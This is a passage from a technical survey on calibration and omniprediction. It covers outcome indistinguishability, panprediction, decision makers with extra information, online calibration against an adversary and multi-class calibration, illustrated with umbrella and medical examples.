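The requirement on the best response is decision OI. Its tests depend only on the prediction and the outcome, so full calibration is enough, though more than necessary. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows that weights that are 1 below some threshold and −1 above it suffice. Losses in the paper range from −1 to 1, so an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ on these tests gives $\varepsilon_1 \le 2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon_2$ is also at most $\varepsilon$, the total error is at most $3\varepsilon$.

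The requirement on the benchmark rules is called *hypothesis OI*. Its tests output $\ell(h(x), y)$ and never look at the prediction. Writing $\Delta\ell(a) = \ell(a,1) - \ell(a,0)$ for the difference the outcome makes to an action, the advantage of such a test is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\ell(h(x))\,(y^* - p(x))\big]\Big|.$$

This is a multiaccuracy condition that uses functions of the case instead of groups. If $h$ outputs only yes or no, $\Delta\ell(h(x))$ takes two values. It is then enough for $p$ to be accurate on average among the cases where $h$ outputs yes and among those where it outputs no, whatever the loss. So for yes-or-no rules, calibrated multiaccuracy makes a predictor an omnipredictor for all bounded losses.

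### Two losses and two rules

Suppose there are 400 days, 100 for each combination of wind and pressure. A forecaster counts the warning signs (wind and low pressure) and predicts a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 when there are zero, one or two.

| Kind of day | Rainy days out of 100 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Windy, low pressure | 80 | 0.8 |
| Windy, high pressure | 40 | 0.5 |
| Calm, low pressure | 60 | 0.5 |
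| Calm, high pressure | 20 | 0.2 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 100 of the 200 days with forecast 0.5. One benchmark rule is to carry an umbrella when it is windy, and the other is to carry one when the pressure is low. The commuter loses 1 for a wrong action and carries the umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or more. The walker whose threshold is 0.25 loses 1 for carrying it on a dry day and 3 for getting wet. Their average losses are as follows.

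| | Commuter, real | Commuter, simulated | Walker, real | Walker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the forecast | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Carry when windy | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Carry when pressure is low | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Calibration makes the real and simulated losses of the best response equal, so $\varepsilon_1 = 0$. In the simulated columns nothing beats the best response, though both rules tie with it for the commuter. The error comes from the benchmark rules. For the commuter, their real and simulated losses differ by 0.05, so by the proof the commuter can do up to 0.05 worse than the best rule. The commuter does exactly that much worse, with a loss of 0.35 against 0.30 for the pressure rule. For the walker $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.10, but the best response had a large enough lead in the simulation that it still beats both rules on real loss.

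The error comes from days with one warning sign, when the forecast is 0.1 too high if the sign is wind and 0.1 too low if it is low pressure. Moving these forecasts halfway to the truth, to 0.45 and 0.55, is enough for the commuter to carry the umbrella exactly when the pressure is low.

A forecaster who looks only at the wind and predicts 0.6 on windy days and 0.4 on calm ones is also perfectly calibrated, but gives the commuter a higher loss of 0.40. The pressure rule would have a loss of 0.50 on outcomes simulated from these forecasts but has a loss of 0.30 on real outcomes, so a test based on it has an advantage of 0.20.

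One can also combine the two requirements in a single test, with the score

$$\ell(h(x), y) - \ell(a_\ell(p(x)), y).$$

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor *loss OI* if these scores have nearly the same average on real and simulated outcomes. Loss OI implies omniprediction but is a stronger condition. For instance, the wind rule does worse on real outcomes than on simulated ones. A test can detect this difference, but the difference doesn't harm anyone who best responds to the forecasts.

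### Rules that output numbers

A benchmark rule may also output a number, such as an estimated risk or a dose. The tests then depend on how the losses vary with that number.

| Losses | What must be uncorrelated with the errors of $p$ |
|---|---|
| Losses of linear and logistic regression | $h(x)$ itself |
| Losses that change slowly with the action | whether $h(x)$ lies in a given short interval |
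| Losses of bounded variation | whether $h(x)$ is at most $w$, for every $w$ |
| All bounded losses | every bounded function of $h(x)$ |

The regression losses are the easiest. Ignoring terms that don't depend on the action $t$, they have the form $g(t) - yt$, so changing the outcome $y$ from 0 to 1 changes the loss by $\Delta\ell(t) = -t$, whatever $g$ is. For half the squared error, for example, $g(t) = t^2/2$. A loss has bounded variation if the total amount it rises and falls as the action goes from 0 to 1 is limited. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, call this a very mild restriction, since it covers squared error, the zero-one loss and, after rescaling, all proper losses.

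For the regression losses, Gopalan and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between ordinary regression and recalibration. In preliminary experiments, the single predictor it produced was always competitive with the best linear predictor fitted to each loss, and sometimes better.

### The original route through multicalibration

*Omnipredictors* has a different proof, which makes no use of simulated outcomes. It starts from multicalibration in the following form: among cases with the same prediction $v$, no benchmark rule is correlated with the outcome. Their covariance is

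$$v(1-v)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid y^*=1] - \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid y^*=0]\big),$$

where both averages are over cases with prediction $v$. If it is zero, $h$ takes the same average action $t$ on cases with outcome 1 as on cases with outcome 0. Now suppose the loss is convex in the action. Replacing varying actions by their average then never raises the average loss, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y^*) \mid p(x)=v] \;\ge\; v\,\ell(t,1) + (1-v)\,\ell(t,0).$$

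The right-hand side is the loss from always taking action $t$ on these cases. Since $v$ is their true outcome frequency, the best response to $v$ is at least as good as $t$, and therefore at least as good as $h$.

This argument applies to each prediction separately, so the benchmark can use a different rule for each one. Okoroafor and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex losses, this stronger guarantee, called *swap omniprediction*, is equivalent to multicalibration.

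The survival program from the section on outcome indistinguishability illustrates the difference, since it is calibrated overall and accurate on average in the group $G$ but not multicalibrated. Suppose a clinic invites patients to a long-term study and gains 0.7 for each one who survives and loses 0.3 for each one who doesn't. Inviting the 500 patients with prediction 0.6 gains 150 in total, while inviting everyone, the best simple rule based on $G$, gains 100. But the clinic could gain 160 by also inviting the patients in $G$ with prediction 0.2, because 40 percent of them survive. Calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees that the clinic does at least as well as the simple rules, but only multicalibration guarantees that it does at least as well as rules that use both the prediction and membership in $G$.

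Multicalibration takes more computation than calibrated multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues count how many times the known algorithms must search for a rule correlated with the predictor's errors. If each successful search finds a correlation of at least $\sigma$, calibrated multiaccuracy takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ searches, and multicalibration with error $\alpha$ takes on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$. With $\alpha = \sigma = 0.1$, calibrated multiaccuracy takes about 100 searches and multicalibration about a million.

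In return, multicalibration covers all convex losses that change slowly with the action, and it only requires searching for the benchmark rules, while loss OI also requires searching for intervals of their outputs. But *Omnipredictors* shows that multicalibration on the benchmark rules can fail for losses that aren't convex. Loss OI can handle these losses with a large enough class of tests.

### How much data omniprediction takes

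Multicalibration needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases because its tests include every pattern of signs on a grid of predictions. Omniprediction needs only the thresholds on that grid, of which there are about $1/\varepsilon$. If the multiaccuracy tests form a finite class $\mathcal{C}$, the number of cases is about

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}| + \log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Minimizing a single loss already takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, so covering all the other losses adds little to the number of cases needed. Researchers took several years to reach this result. The table ignores logarithmic factors and the complexity of the benchmark class.

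| | Predictor | Cases needed | At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan and colleagues, 2022 | deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 10 billion |
| Okoroafor and colleagues, January 2025 | randomised | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues, October 2025 | deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| Noarov and Roth, June 2026 | deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |

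Noarov and Roth get the last rate by applying their method of interval hints to the tests for omniprediction.

These rates describe how much data is needed and leave out computing time. The version by Okoroafor and colleagues with the best rate for general classes keeps a weight for every rule in a large list. They also give an efficient version that leaves the search to a standard loss-minimization algorithm, but for losses of bounded variation their analysis of it requires about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cases. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm needs that many.

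### Panprediction

An omnipredictor's guarantee is an average over the whole population, and many users care about only part of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a hospital where a doctor in intensive care wants as few wrong calls as possible, an actuary wants accurate probabilities, and each looks at different, overlapping groups of patients. A *panpredictor* is an omnipredictor within every group of a chosen collection. For a group that makes up a share $P$ of the population, the best response must do as well as the best benchmark rule for that group, up to an error of

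$$\varepsilon/\sqrt{P}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the allowance is 0.02 for a group that makes up a quarter of the population and 0.1 for one that makes up one percent. The allowance is larger for small groups because a sample of size $n$ contains only about $nP$ members of a group with probability $P$, so an average over them is off by about $1/\sqrt{nP}$. This equals the allowance, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{P}$, when $n = 1/\varepsilon^2$.

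The three-step proof works within each group if the tests use only that group's members. The forecaster who counts warning signs shows why this is a stronger requirement. For a commuter who goes out only on windy days, the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.8, so the commuter always carries the umbrella and loses 0.40 on average. The pressure rule would lose 0.30 on the same days. The shortfall of 0.10 is twice that over all days. Half of it is because the forecaster isn't calibrated on windy days, and half is because the pressure rule does better on them than in the simulation.

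The amount of data needed depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. Balakrishnan and colleagues obtained the same rates for panprediction as for omniprediction, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with a randomised predictor and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ with a deterministic one. Noarov and Roth again reduced the deterministic rate to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

### Decision makers who know more than the predictor

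All these guarantees compare the prediction with rules based on the record $x$. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects, in a post on a statistics blog, that people often consult a predictor because they expect to have information it lacks. A doctor, for example, can talk to the patient and notice their mood. Hullman points out that if doctors had nothing to add, we could automate the decision. She considers it almost a tautology to say that calibration is sufficient for someone who sees only the prediction.

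A calibrated forecast can mislead someone with extra information. Suppose a forecaster sees only the cloud cover, and the commuter also sees the wind. Wind brings rain when the cloud is thin, but tends to drive thick cloud away. Days can have thin or thick cloud and be windy or calm, and all four combinations are equally common.

| | Forecast | Rain on calm days | Rain on windy days |
|---|---|---|---|
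| Thin cloud | 0.4 | 10% | 70% |
| Thick cloud | 0.6 | 80% | 40% |

The forecasts are exactly the Bayes predictor for a record that contains only cloud cover. The commuter is also right that windy days are rainier overall, since it rains on 55 percent of them and 45 percent of calm days. But it rains on only 40 percent of windy days with a forecast of 0.6, even though the forecast and the wind both seem to be good reasons to carry an umbrella.

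Trusting the forecast alone gives the commuter an average loss of 0.40. Suppose the commuter instead uses both signals sensibly, meaning that a higher forecast or more wind never makes them leave the umbrella at home. The best rule of this kind is to carry it unless the forecast is 0.4 and the day is calm, which gives an average loss of 0.30. The best rule of all is to carry it only on windy days with thin cloud and calm days with thick cloud, which gives an average loss of 0.25. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many such situations, where the predictions are perfectly calibrated but every rule that responds sensibly to both signals is suboptimal.

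Their remedy is to give the predictor the person's own confidence and calibrate within each level of it. The commuter would then get forecasts of 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 for the four kinds of day, and responding optimally to these gives the loss of 0.25. Each case has only one confidence level, so the groups don't overlap, and one can simply recalibrate each one separately.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also analysed about 15,000 predictions that 471 people made on four tasks, such as dating paintings or recognising cities, before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. The advice improved people's judgements in all four tasks, but those judgements were better than the classifier's only in the city task, where the outcome frequency almost always rose with both the person's and the classifier's confidence. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody in the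 study received recalibrated advice.

### Testing against the expert's information

The expert's predictions can also serve as a test. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, first divide the cases into subsets in which no model from a chosen class has a covariance above $\alpha$ with the outcome $y^*$, so these models are little help in telling the cases in a subset apart. They then check whether the expert's predictions $\hat{y}$ are correlated with the outcome within a subset. If the prediction for every case in the subset is the subset's outcome frequency $v$, the covariance of $\hat{y}$ and $y^*$ is the average of $\hat{y}\,(y^* - v)$, which is the distinguishing advantage of a test that uses the expert's prediction.

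In the example with clouds, the covariance of wind and rain is 0.15 on days with forecast 0.4 and −0.10 on days with forecast 0.6. Over all days it is 0.025, because the positive and negative covariances mostly cancel. Checking the days with each forecast separately therefore reveals much more of what the commuter knows.

A nonzero covariance $c$ also guarantees an improvement. Let $V$ be the variance of the outcome in a subset. The squared error of any model $f$ in the class is at least

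$$V + \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, y^*) \;\ge\; V - 2\alpha.$$

A linear regression of the outcome on the expert's prediction has a squared error of $V - c^2/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})$. The prediction lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 and the regression's error is at most $V - 4c^2$. The regression therefore beats every model in the class by at least $4c^2 - 2\alpha$. Where the expert adds nothing ($c = 0$), the regression gives their prediction zero weight.

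Alur and colleagues applied this to 500 chest X-rays that eight leading models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients (29.6 percent), and the radiologists could pick out some of the healthy patients in this group. The first radiologist correctly identified 42.9 percent of the healthy patients in the group and 84.0 percent of the sick ones.

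The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition, so following the models was right 106 times and following the first radiologist 107 times. The radiologist's opinion is therefore useful mainly to someone for whom a false alarm is worse than a missed case, or as one input to a probability. The covariance is about 0.055, so the bound guarantees that using the opinion as an input lowers squared error by at least 0.012, from 0.203. The "true" diagnosis was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of this covariance could come from habits that radiologists share.

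The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no extra information, but they noticed something that the eight models missed. The meaning of a positive result depends on the class. If the class contains every rule that is efficiently computable from the record, an expert who beats it must know something that isn't in the record. With a smaller class, a better model might make the expert unnecessary.

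In a second experiment, people guessed from photographs whether a team had solved an escape-room puzzle. Alur and colleagues used all regression trees of depth at most five as the class. The resulting predictor was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best group of people. But human guesses carried information within every nonempty subset.

This reply to Hullman's objection has limits. It requires past cases with records of both the expert's prediction and the outcome, so it can't measure what a doctor would notice about a new kind of patient. Covariance detects only linear relationships, so a value of zero doesn't prove that the expert knows nothing. For rich classes of models, it can also be hard to find the subsets.

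Experts often decide when to follow a predictor. One doctor may ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another may ignore it for patients over 65. The score should then predict well for the patients on whom each doctor uses it. Alur and colleagues show that a suitably multicalibrated predictor achieves this for squared error, provided that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, can describe when each doctor follows the score. If doctors may override the score in arbitrary ways, only the Bayes predictor is good enough for all of them.

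### What else the guarantee assumes

Omniprediction applies to new cases from the population that supplied the data. If a hospital starts to admit different patients, both steps of the proof that compares real and simulated outcomes may fail. Hullman mentions this as another reason to keep a human involved, since an expert may recognise that a model's assumptions no longer hold even though its confidence scores haven't changed.

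The guarantee also assumes that decisions don't change the outcomes. This is reasonable when predicting rain or whether a patient has a collapsed lung today, but not when predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, if a high prediction leads the staff to arrange home visits. The visits may prevent the return, and the prediction will then look too high. Past decisions can also hide outcomes, as when a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers have extended loss OI to predictions that influence outcomes, but the proof above doesn't cover that case.

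Finally, the value of the guarantee depends on the benchmark class. If the class contains only constant actions, such as always carrying an umbrella, then a constant forecast at the base rate is an omnipredictor with zero error for every loss. A richer class makes the guarantee more valuable, but requires more data and a harder search. In another post, Hullman doubts that multicalibration is realistic when records are high-dimensional, and cites medical researchers who consider calibration for every combination of attributes utopian.

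The sample rates partly resolve this doubt. For a million tests and an error of 0.01, the formulas give about 180,000 cases for omniprediction and 1.1 million for multicalibration, ignoring constants. A large health system may have that many records of a common condition, but a single clinic or a study of a rare disease will not.

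## Do the guarantees hold when an adversary picks the outcomes?

The predictors in the earlier sections learned from past cases and then made predictions for new cases from the same population. In *online prediction*, future cases need not resemble past ones. On each of $T$ days, a forecaster states a probability of rain and an opponent decides whether it rains. The opponent knows the forecaster's method and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. If the method uses coin flips, the opponent must decide before seeing that day's flips. A guarantee that holds against every such opponent also holds when the climate changes or a hospital starts to admit different patients.

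Researchers usually state online results as a total error, which is $T$ times the average error. If the total grows more slowly than $T$, the average error shrinks to zero. For example, a total of $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 over a million days, or 0.01 per day.

### Forecasting without coin flips

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the opponent can work out today's forecast and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The frequency of rain then differs from every forecast value by at least 1/2, so the average ECE is at least 1/2. The commuter, who carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 1/2, is wrong every day and would have been right every day by doing the opposite. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is therefore 1 per day, the highest possible value.

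Smooth calibration error doesn't have this problem. A forecaster who alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 against this opponent becomes the "bad" predictor from the discussion of noise, whose smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method that keeps the total distance to calibration below $2\sqrt{T}+1$ for any sequence of outcomes.

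### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes the forecasts can bring the average ECE as close to zero as desired against every opponent. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". The paper circulated as a report in 1991 and was published in 1998.

Hart found a short proof in 1995, using the kind of minimax argument that also proves Sandroni's theorem. Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal a strategy in advance, so that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. The forecaster rounds this chance to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values and states the result. There are two sources of error:

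- Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ per day.
- If $n$ days share a forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The worst case is that all $N$ values are equally common, so that $n = T/N$. Together they then add $N\sqrt{T/N}/2$, which is $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ per day.

With $T = N^3$ days, both terms are $1/(2N)$, so the average ECE is at most $1/N$. This bound is 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million.

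The game has finitely many days and possible forecasts, so the minimax theorem turns these separate replies into a single randomized strategy that guarantees the same error without knowing the opponent's strategy. Again, the proof shows only that such a strategy exists.

### How a coin flip protects the forecaster

The betting game that produced predictors from past cases, in which the opponent bets on tests, also gives an explicit method. Each day, these bets amount to a stake $S(v)$ on each possible forecast $v$, and the opponent wins $S(v)(y - v)$ if the forecast is $v$ and the outcome is $y$. A positive stake is a bet that rain is more likely than forecast. Without risking a loss, the forecaster can say 0 if $S(0) \le 0$, or 1 if $S(1) \ge 0$. Otherwise the stake changes from positive to zero or negative between two neighbouring values on the grid.

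Suppose the stake is 0.3 at forecast 0.5 and −0.6 at forecast 0.6. The forecaster says 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3. The opponent's expected winnings are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rain:}&\quad \tfrac23 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.5 - \tfrac13 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.4 = 0.02,\\
\text{dry:}&\quad -\tfrac23 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.6 = 0.02.
\end{aligned}$$

The weather makes no difference to the opponent's expected winnings, and a finer grid makes them smaller.

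Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show that this step is the only addition standard online learning needs. The opponent's betting scheme is an example of a *no-regret* learner. Its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best single test, limits the total error and is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$. Any no-regret learner will do, so existing algorithms for late or missing outcomes carry over to calibration. Farina and Perdomo also prove a converse, that an efficient method for online multicalibration can be used to find such draws efficiently.

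For ECE, this method gives $T^{2/3}$ again and not $\sqrt{T}$, because ECE has a separate test for every pattern of signs on the grid.

### The best known rates

Gopalan and Hu listed the known rates in 2025, and two papers from autumn 2026 have improved on their list. The table shows how fast the total error grows, ignoring constants. The text below explains the last two rows.

| Measure | Some forecaster guarantees | No forecaster can guarantee less than |
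|---|---|---|
| ECE | $T^{0.66295}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Distance to calibration | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| CDL | $T^{1/2}\log T$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| U-calibration error | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Multicalibration (ECE within groups) | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms | $T^{2/3}$ |

For ECE, nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit value, 0.662942288. For a million days, $T^{0.662942288}$ is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$, so the gain is small in practice.

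The improvement comes from deliberately wrong forecasts. Suppose it has rained on three more days than expected when the forecast was 0.6. If today's chance of rain is 0.5, forecasting 0.6 reduces this surplus by 0.1 on average. The forecaster can cancel old errors this way only if the opponent later chooses a chance of rain on the right side of the old forecast, which in this example means below 0.6.

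Dagan and colleagues studied this as a game on a row of cells, which represent ranges of forecasts. One player points to an empty cell and the other marks it with a plus (too much rain) or a minus (too little). Before marking the cell, the second player may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right. The remaining signs represent errors that the forecaster couldn't cancel. Dai and Fishelson found a marking strategy with a better bound on the number of remaining signs, but their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it gives no efficient forecasting method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method whose error bound has an unspecified exponent below 2/3.

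For smooth calibration error, the lower bound in the 2025 survey was only $T^{1/3}$. If fair coin flips decide whether it rains, a forecaster can keep the error far below $\sqrt{T}$, even though the number of rainy days typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\sqrt{T}$. After a surplus of rain, the forecaster can forecast slightly more than 1/2 until the surplus disappears.

Ji and Gu, who developed their proof partly with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, use an opponent who makes this correction add more error. The opponent raises the chance of rain when there is a surplus. With $T = 10{,}000$ and a surplus of 20 rainy days, the chance is 0.65, so the forecaster must forecast 0.70 to reduce the surplus by 0.05 a day. Under the slowly changing weight $\tfrac12 - p$, this gives an expected score of $(-0.2)(-0.05) = 0.01$ a day. Against a fair coin, the same correction requires a forecast of 0.55 and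 gives a score of only 0.0025. If the surplus reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$, the opponent makes it rain every day from then on, so the surplus can never shrink. The opponent does the reverse when there is a shortage of rain. Every forecaster therefore has an expected total error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, or about 6 for 10,000 days. A similar opponent who fixes all outcomes in advance, knowing only the forecaster's method, can force an error of the same order.

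### Why good decisions are easier to guarantee

Hu and Wu achieve a lower rate for CDL than any forecaster can achieve for ECE. They use the fact that an error causes a loss only if it moves a forecast across a decision threshold.

Suppose an opponent uses 100 different probabilities of rain, spread evenly between 0 and 1, on 100 days each, and the forecaster states each one correctly. Random variation will put the frequency of rain after each forecast off by about 0.03 on average, so the total ECE over the 10,000 days is about 300. The commuter loses only about 25 more in total than with the best rule in hindsight, because few forecasts are close enough to 0.5 for a random error to matter.

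The opponent could instead put every forecast at the commuter's threshold by making each day a fair coin flip. All 10,000 days then share the forecast 0.5, and the frequency of rain differs from 0.5 by only about 0.004. The ECE and the commuter's loss are both about 40. The opponent can create large errors in many forecasts or place all forecasts next to a threshold, but can't do both. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) attributes the rate for CDL to the yes-or-no outcome, which leaves the opponent with only two loss functions to choose from.

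As with the SCDL, the logarithm in Hu and Wu's bound outweighs the better exponent until $T$ reaches about 20 million, if we ignore constants.

### Comparing with the best fixed action

Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier reached $\sqrt{T}$ for a weaker guarantee, which bounds the *U-calibration error*. This error is the most that any decision maker with bounded payoffs loses compared with the best single action in hindsight, such as carrying an umbrella every day. The forecaster doesn't need to know who will use the forecasts.

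Their algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method for repeated decisions that chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its past payoff. If it has rained on a fraction $\bar{x}$ of the $n$ days so far, the forecaster draws a random forecast that is at most $v$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2n(\bar{x} - v)/\sqrt{T}}}$$

for every $v$ below 1. Someone with threshold $v$ who best responds then acts with exactly the probabilities Hedge would give them. Take $T = 10{,}000$ and a past rain frequency of 60 percent. The commuter carries the umbrella with probability 0.55 after 100 days and almost certainly after 5,000. The same draw works for every threshold at once, and two-action tasks come within a factor of two of the worst case.

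A forecaster can have almost no U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. The forecaster always states the frequency of rain so far, which is 1 in the first half and then falls to 1/2. In the limit of a long period, nobody who acts on these forecasts does worse than with the best fixed action. But the average ECE is about 0.35. The commuter carries the umbrella every day, and could have been right every day by leaving it at home whenever the forecast was below 1, a missed opportunity that CDL measures as a loss of 0.5 per day.

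Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on who produces the outcomes. An opponent who cares what the decision maker does can exploit someone who is protected only against fixed actions, but the weather can't. Hu and Wu showed that the bound for the stronger guarantee is only a logarithmic factor larger, so the weaker guarantee's main remaining advantage is its simple algorithm.

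### Groups make calibration harder

Deliberately wrong forecasts stop helping if the forecaster must also be calibrated within certain groups of days. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves this with an opponent who announces each day's true chance of rain, cycling through about $T^{1/3}$ values. The three groups are the days when the forecast is above the announced chance by more than a margin of order $T^{-1/3}$, below it by more than that margin, or within the margin.

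A forecast well above or below the truth adds at least this margin to the error of its group. Errors in these two groups point in the same direction on average, so they can't cancel, and giving such forecasts on most days adds about $T \cdot T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$ to the total error. If the forecaster mostly stays close to the truth, it announces each chance on about $T^{2/3}$ days, with a random error of about $T^{1/3}$ for each chance. Summing over the $T^{1/3}$ values gives $T^{2/3}$ again. Online multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than online calibration, even with three groups that don't overlap.

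These groups depend on the forecast. If the groups instead depend only on the day's record and their number is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups and keep the lower exponent. But the paper shows that the $T^{2/3}$ bound returns, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of such groups grows like $\log^3 T$. Omniprediction avoids this bound because it needs far fewer tests. Noarov and Roth note that online algorithms achieve it with a total error of about $\sqrt{T}$.

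### What success means without knowledge

As with Sandroni's theorem, success that is guaranteed for every sequence of outcomes is not evidence that the forecaster understands the weather. There may be no fixed Bayes predictor to approximate, because the opponent can change the chance of rain in response to earlier forecasts. The guarantee is that the forecasts match the outcomes on average over the $T$ days already played, and it does not cover later days on which the forecaster has stopped updating.

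A low CDL still means that someone who acts on the forecasts could not have done much better over those days with another rule based on them. But the forecasts may contain little information, as when a forecaster ignores the wind and predicts about 0.5 every day.

However, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can improve on one who does. *Calibeating* (2022) shows how to produce calibrated forecasts whose average squared error is lower than another forecaster's by nearly that forecaster's squared calibration error. The method groups days by the other forecaster's forecast and calibrates separately within each group. Take the overconfident forecaster who says 0 on calm days, when it rains 20 percent of the time, and 1 on windy days, when it rains 80 percent of the time. The new forecaster gets its information about the wind only from these forecasts. Its own forecasts approach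 0.2 and 0.8, and its average squared error approaches 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the overconfident forecaster.

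## Does the view extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes?

Many predictions concern more than two possible outcomes, such as which of seven conditions a skin lesion shows. The comparison of real and simulated outcomes carries over directly. With $k$ possible labels, a prediction $p(x)$ is a list of $k$ probabilities that add up to 1. Write the real outcome $y^*$ as a list too, with a 1 for the label that occurs and 0 for every other label. To get the simulated outcome $y^p$, we roll a $k$-sided die weighted by $p(x)$. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if

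$$\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

for every list $v$ that it predicts, so that among the cases with this list, each label occurs as often as the list states. As with two outcomes, this holds exactly when $(p(x), y^*)$ and $(p(x), y^p)$ have the same distribution.

### Why full calibration is out of reach

On a grid with spacing 0.1, a prediction distributes ten tenths among the labels, which can happen in $\binom{k+9}{10}$ ways.

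| Labels | Cells in the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 100 | about 43 trillion |

With 100 cases per cell, checking a predictor for ten labels would take over nine million cases. A cleverer method might avoid checking every cell, but Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated still takes a number of cases exponential in $k$.

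The proof adapts the two worlds that made the expected calibration error (ECE) hard to estimate. Nobody can tell these worlds apart until a prediction repeats.

Slowly changing weights solved this problem for two outcomes because a large number of different predictions must lie close together, but with many labels they can be far apart. Suppose a predictor gives probability $2/k$ to each label in one half of the $k$ labels and 0 to the rest. Two random halves share about half of their labels, so their lists of probabilities differ by about 1 in total, and exponentially many lists can be roughly this far from one another. A slowly changing weight can then be set separately for each list. Gopalan and colleagues therefore get the same exponential bound for smooth calibration error with all slowly changing weights, and for the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor.

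### Checking one label at a time

Practitioners usually check much less. *Confidence calibration* concerns only the highest probability in each list. Among cases where it is 0.8, the corresponding label should be correct 80 percent of the time. *Top-label calibration* requires this separately for each label that is given the highest probability. *Class-wise calibration* requires each label's probabilities to be calibrated separately.

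A predictor can meet all three conditions and still mislead someone. For example, it might give the same list to everyone within each of two equally large groups of patients with skin lesions.

| | Mole | Wart | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Cancer (melanoma or carcinoma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, predicted | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Group 1, real | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group 2, predicted | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
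| Group 2, real | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The top label is always "mole", with a predicted probability of 0.4, and 40 percent of all lesions are moles. The predicted probability of melanoma is always 0.3, and 30 percent of all lesions are melanomas. The predicted probabilities for warts and carcinomas are exactly right in each group.

Suppose a clinic gets a payoff of 1 for removing a cancer or leaving a harmless lesion alone, and 0 otherwise. It removes the lesions in group 1 and leaves those in group 2. The clinic expects an average payoff of 0.6 but gets 0.4, and it would have got 0.6 by doing the opposite. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with photographs, where the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" can each be calibrated although their sum is not.

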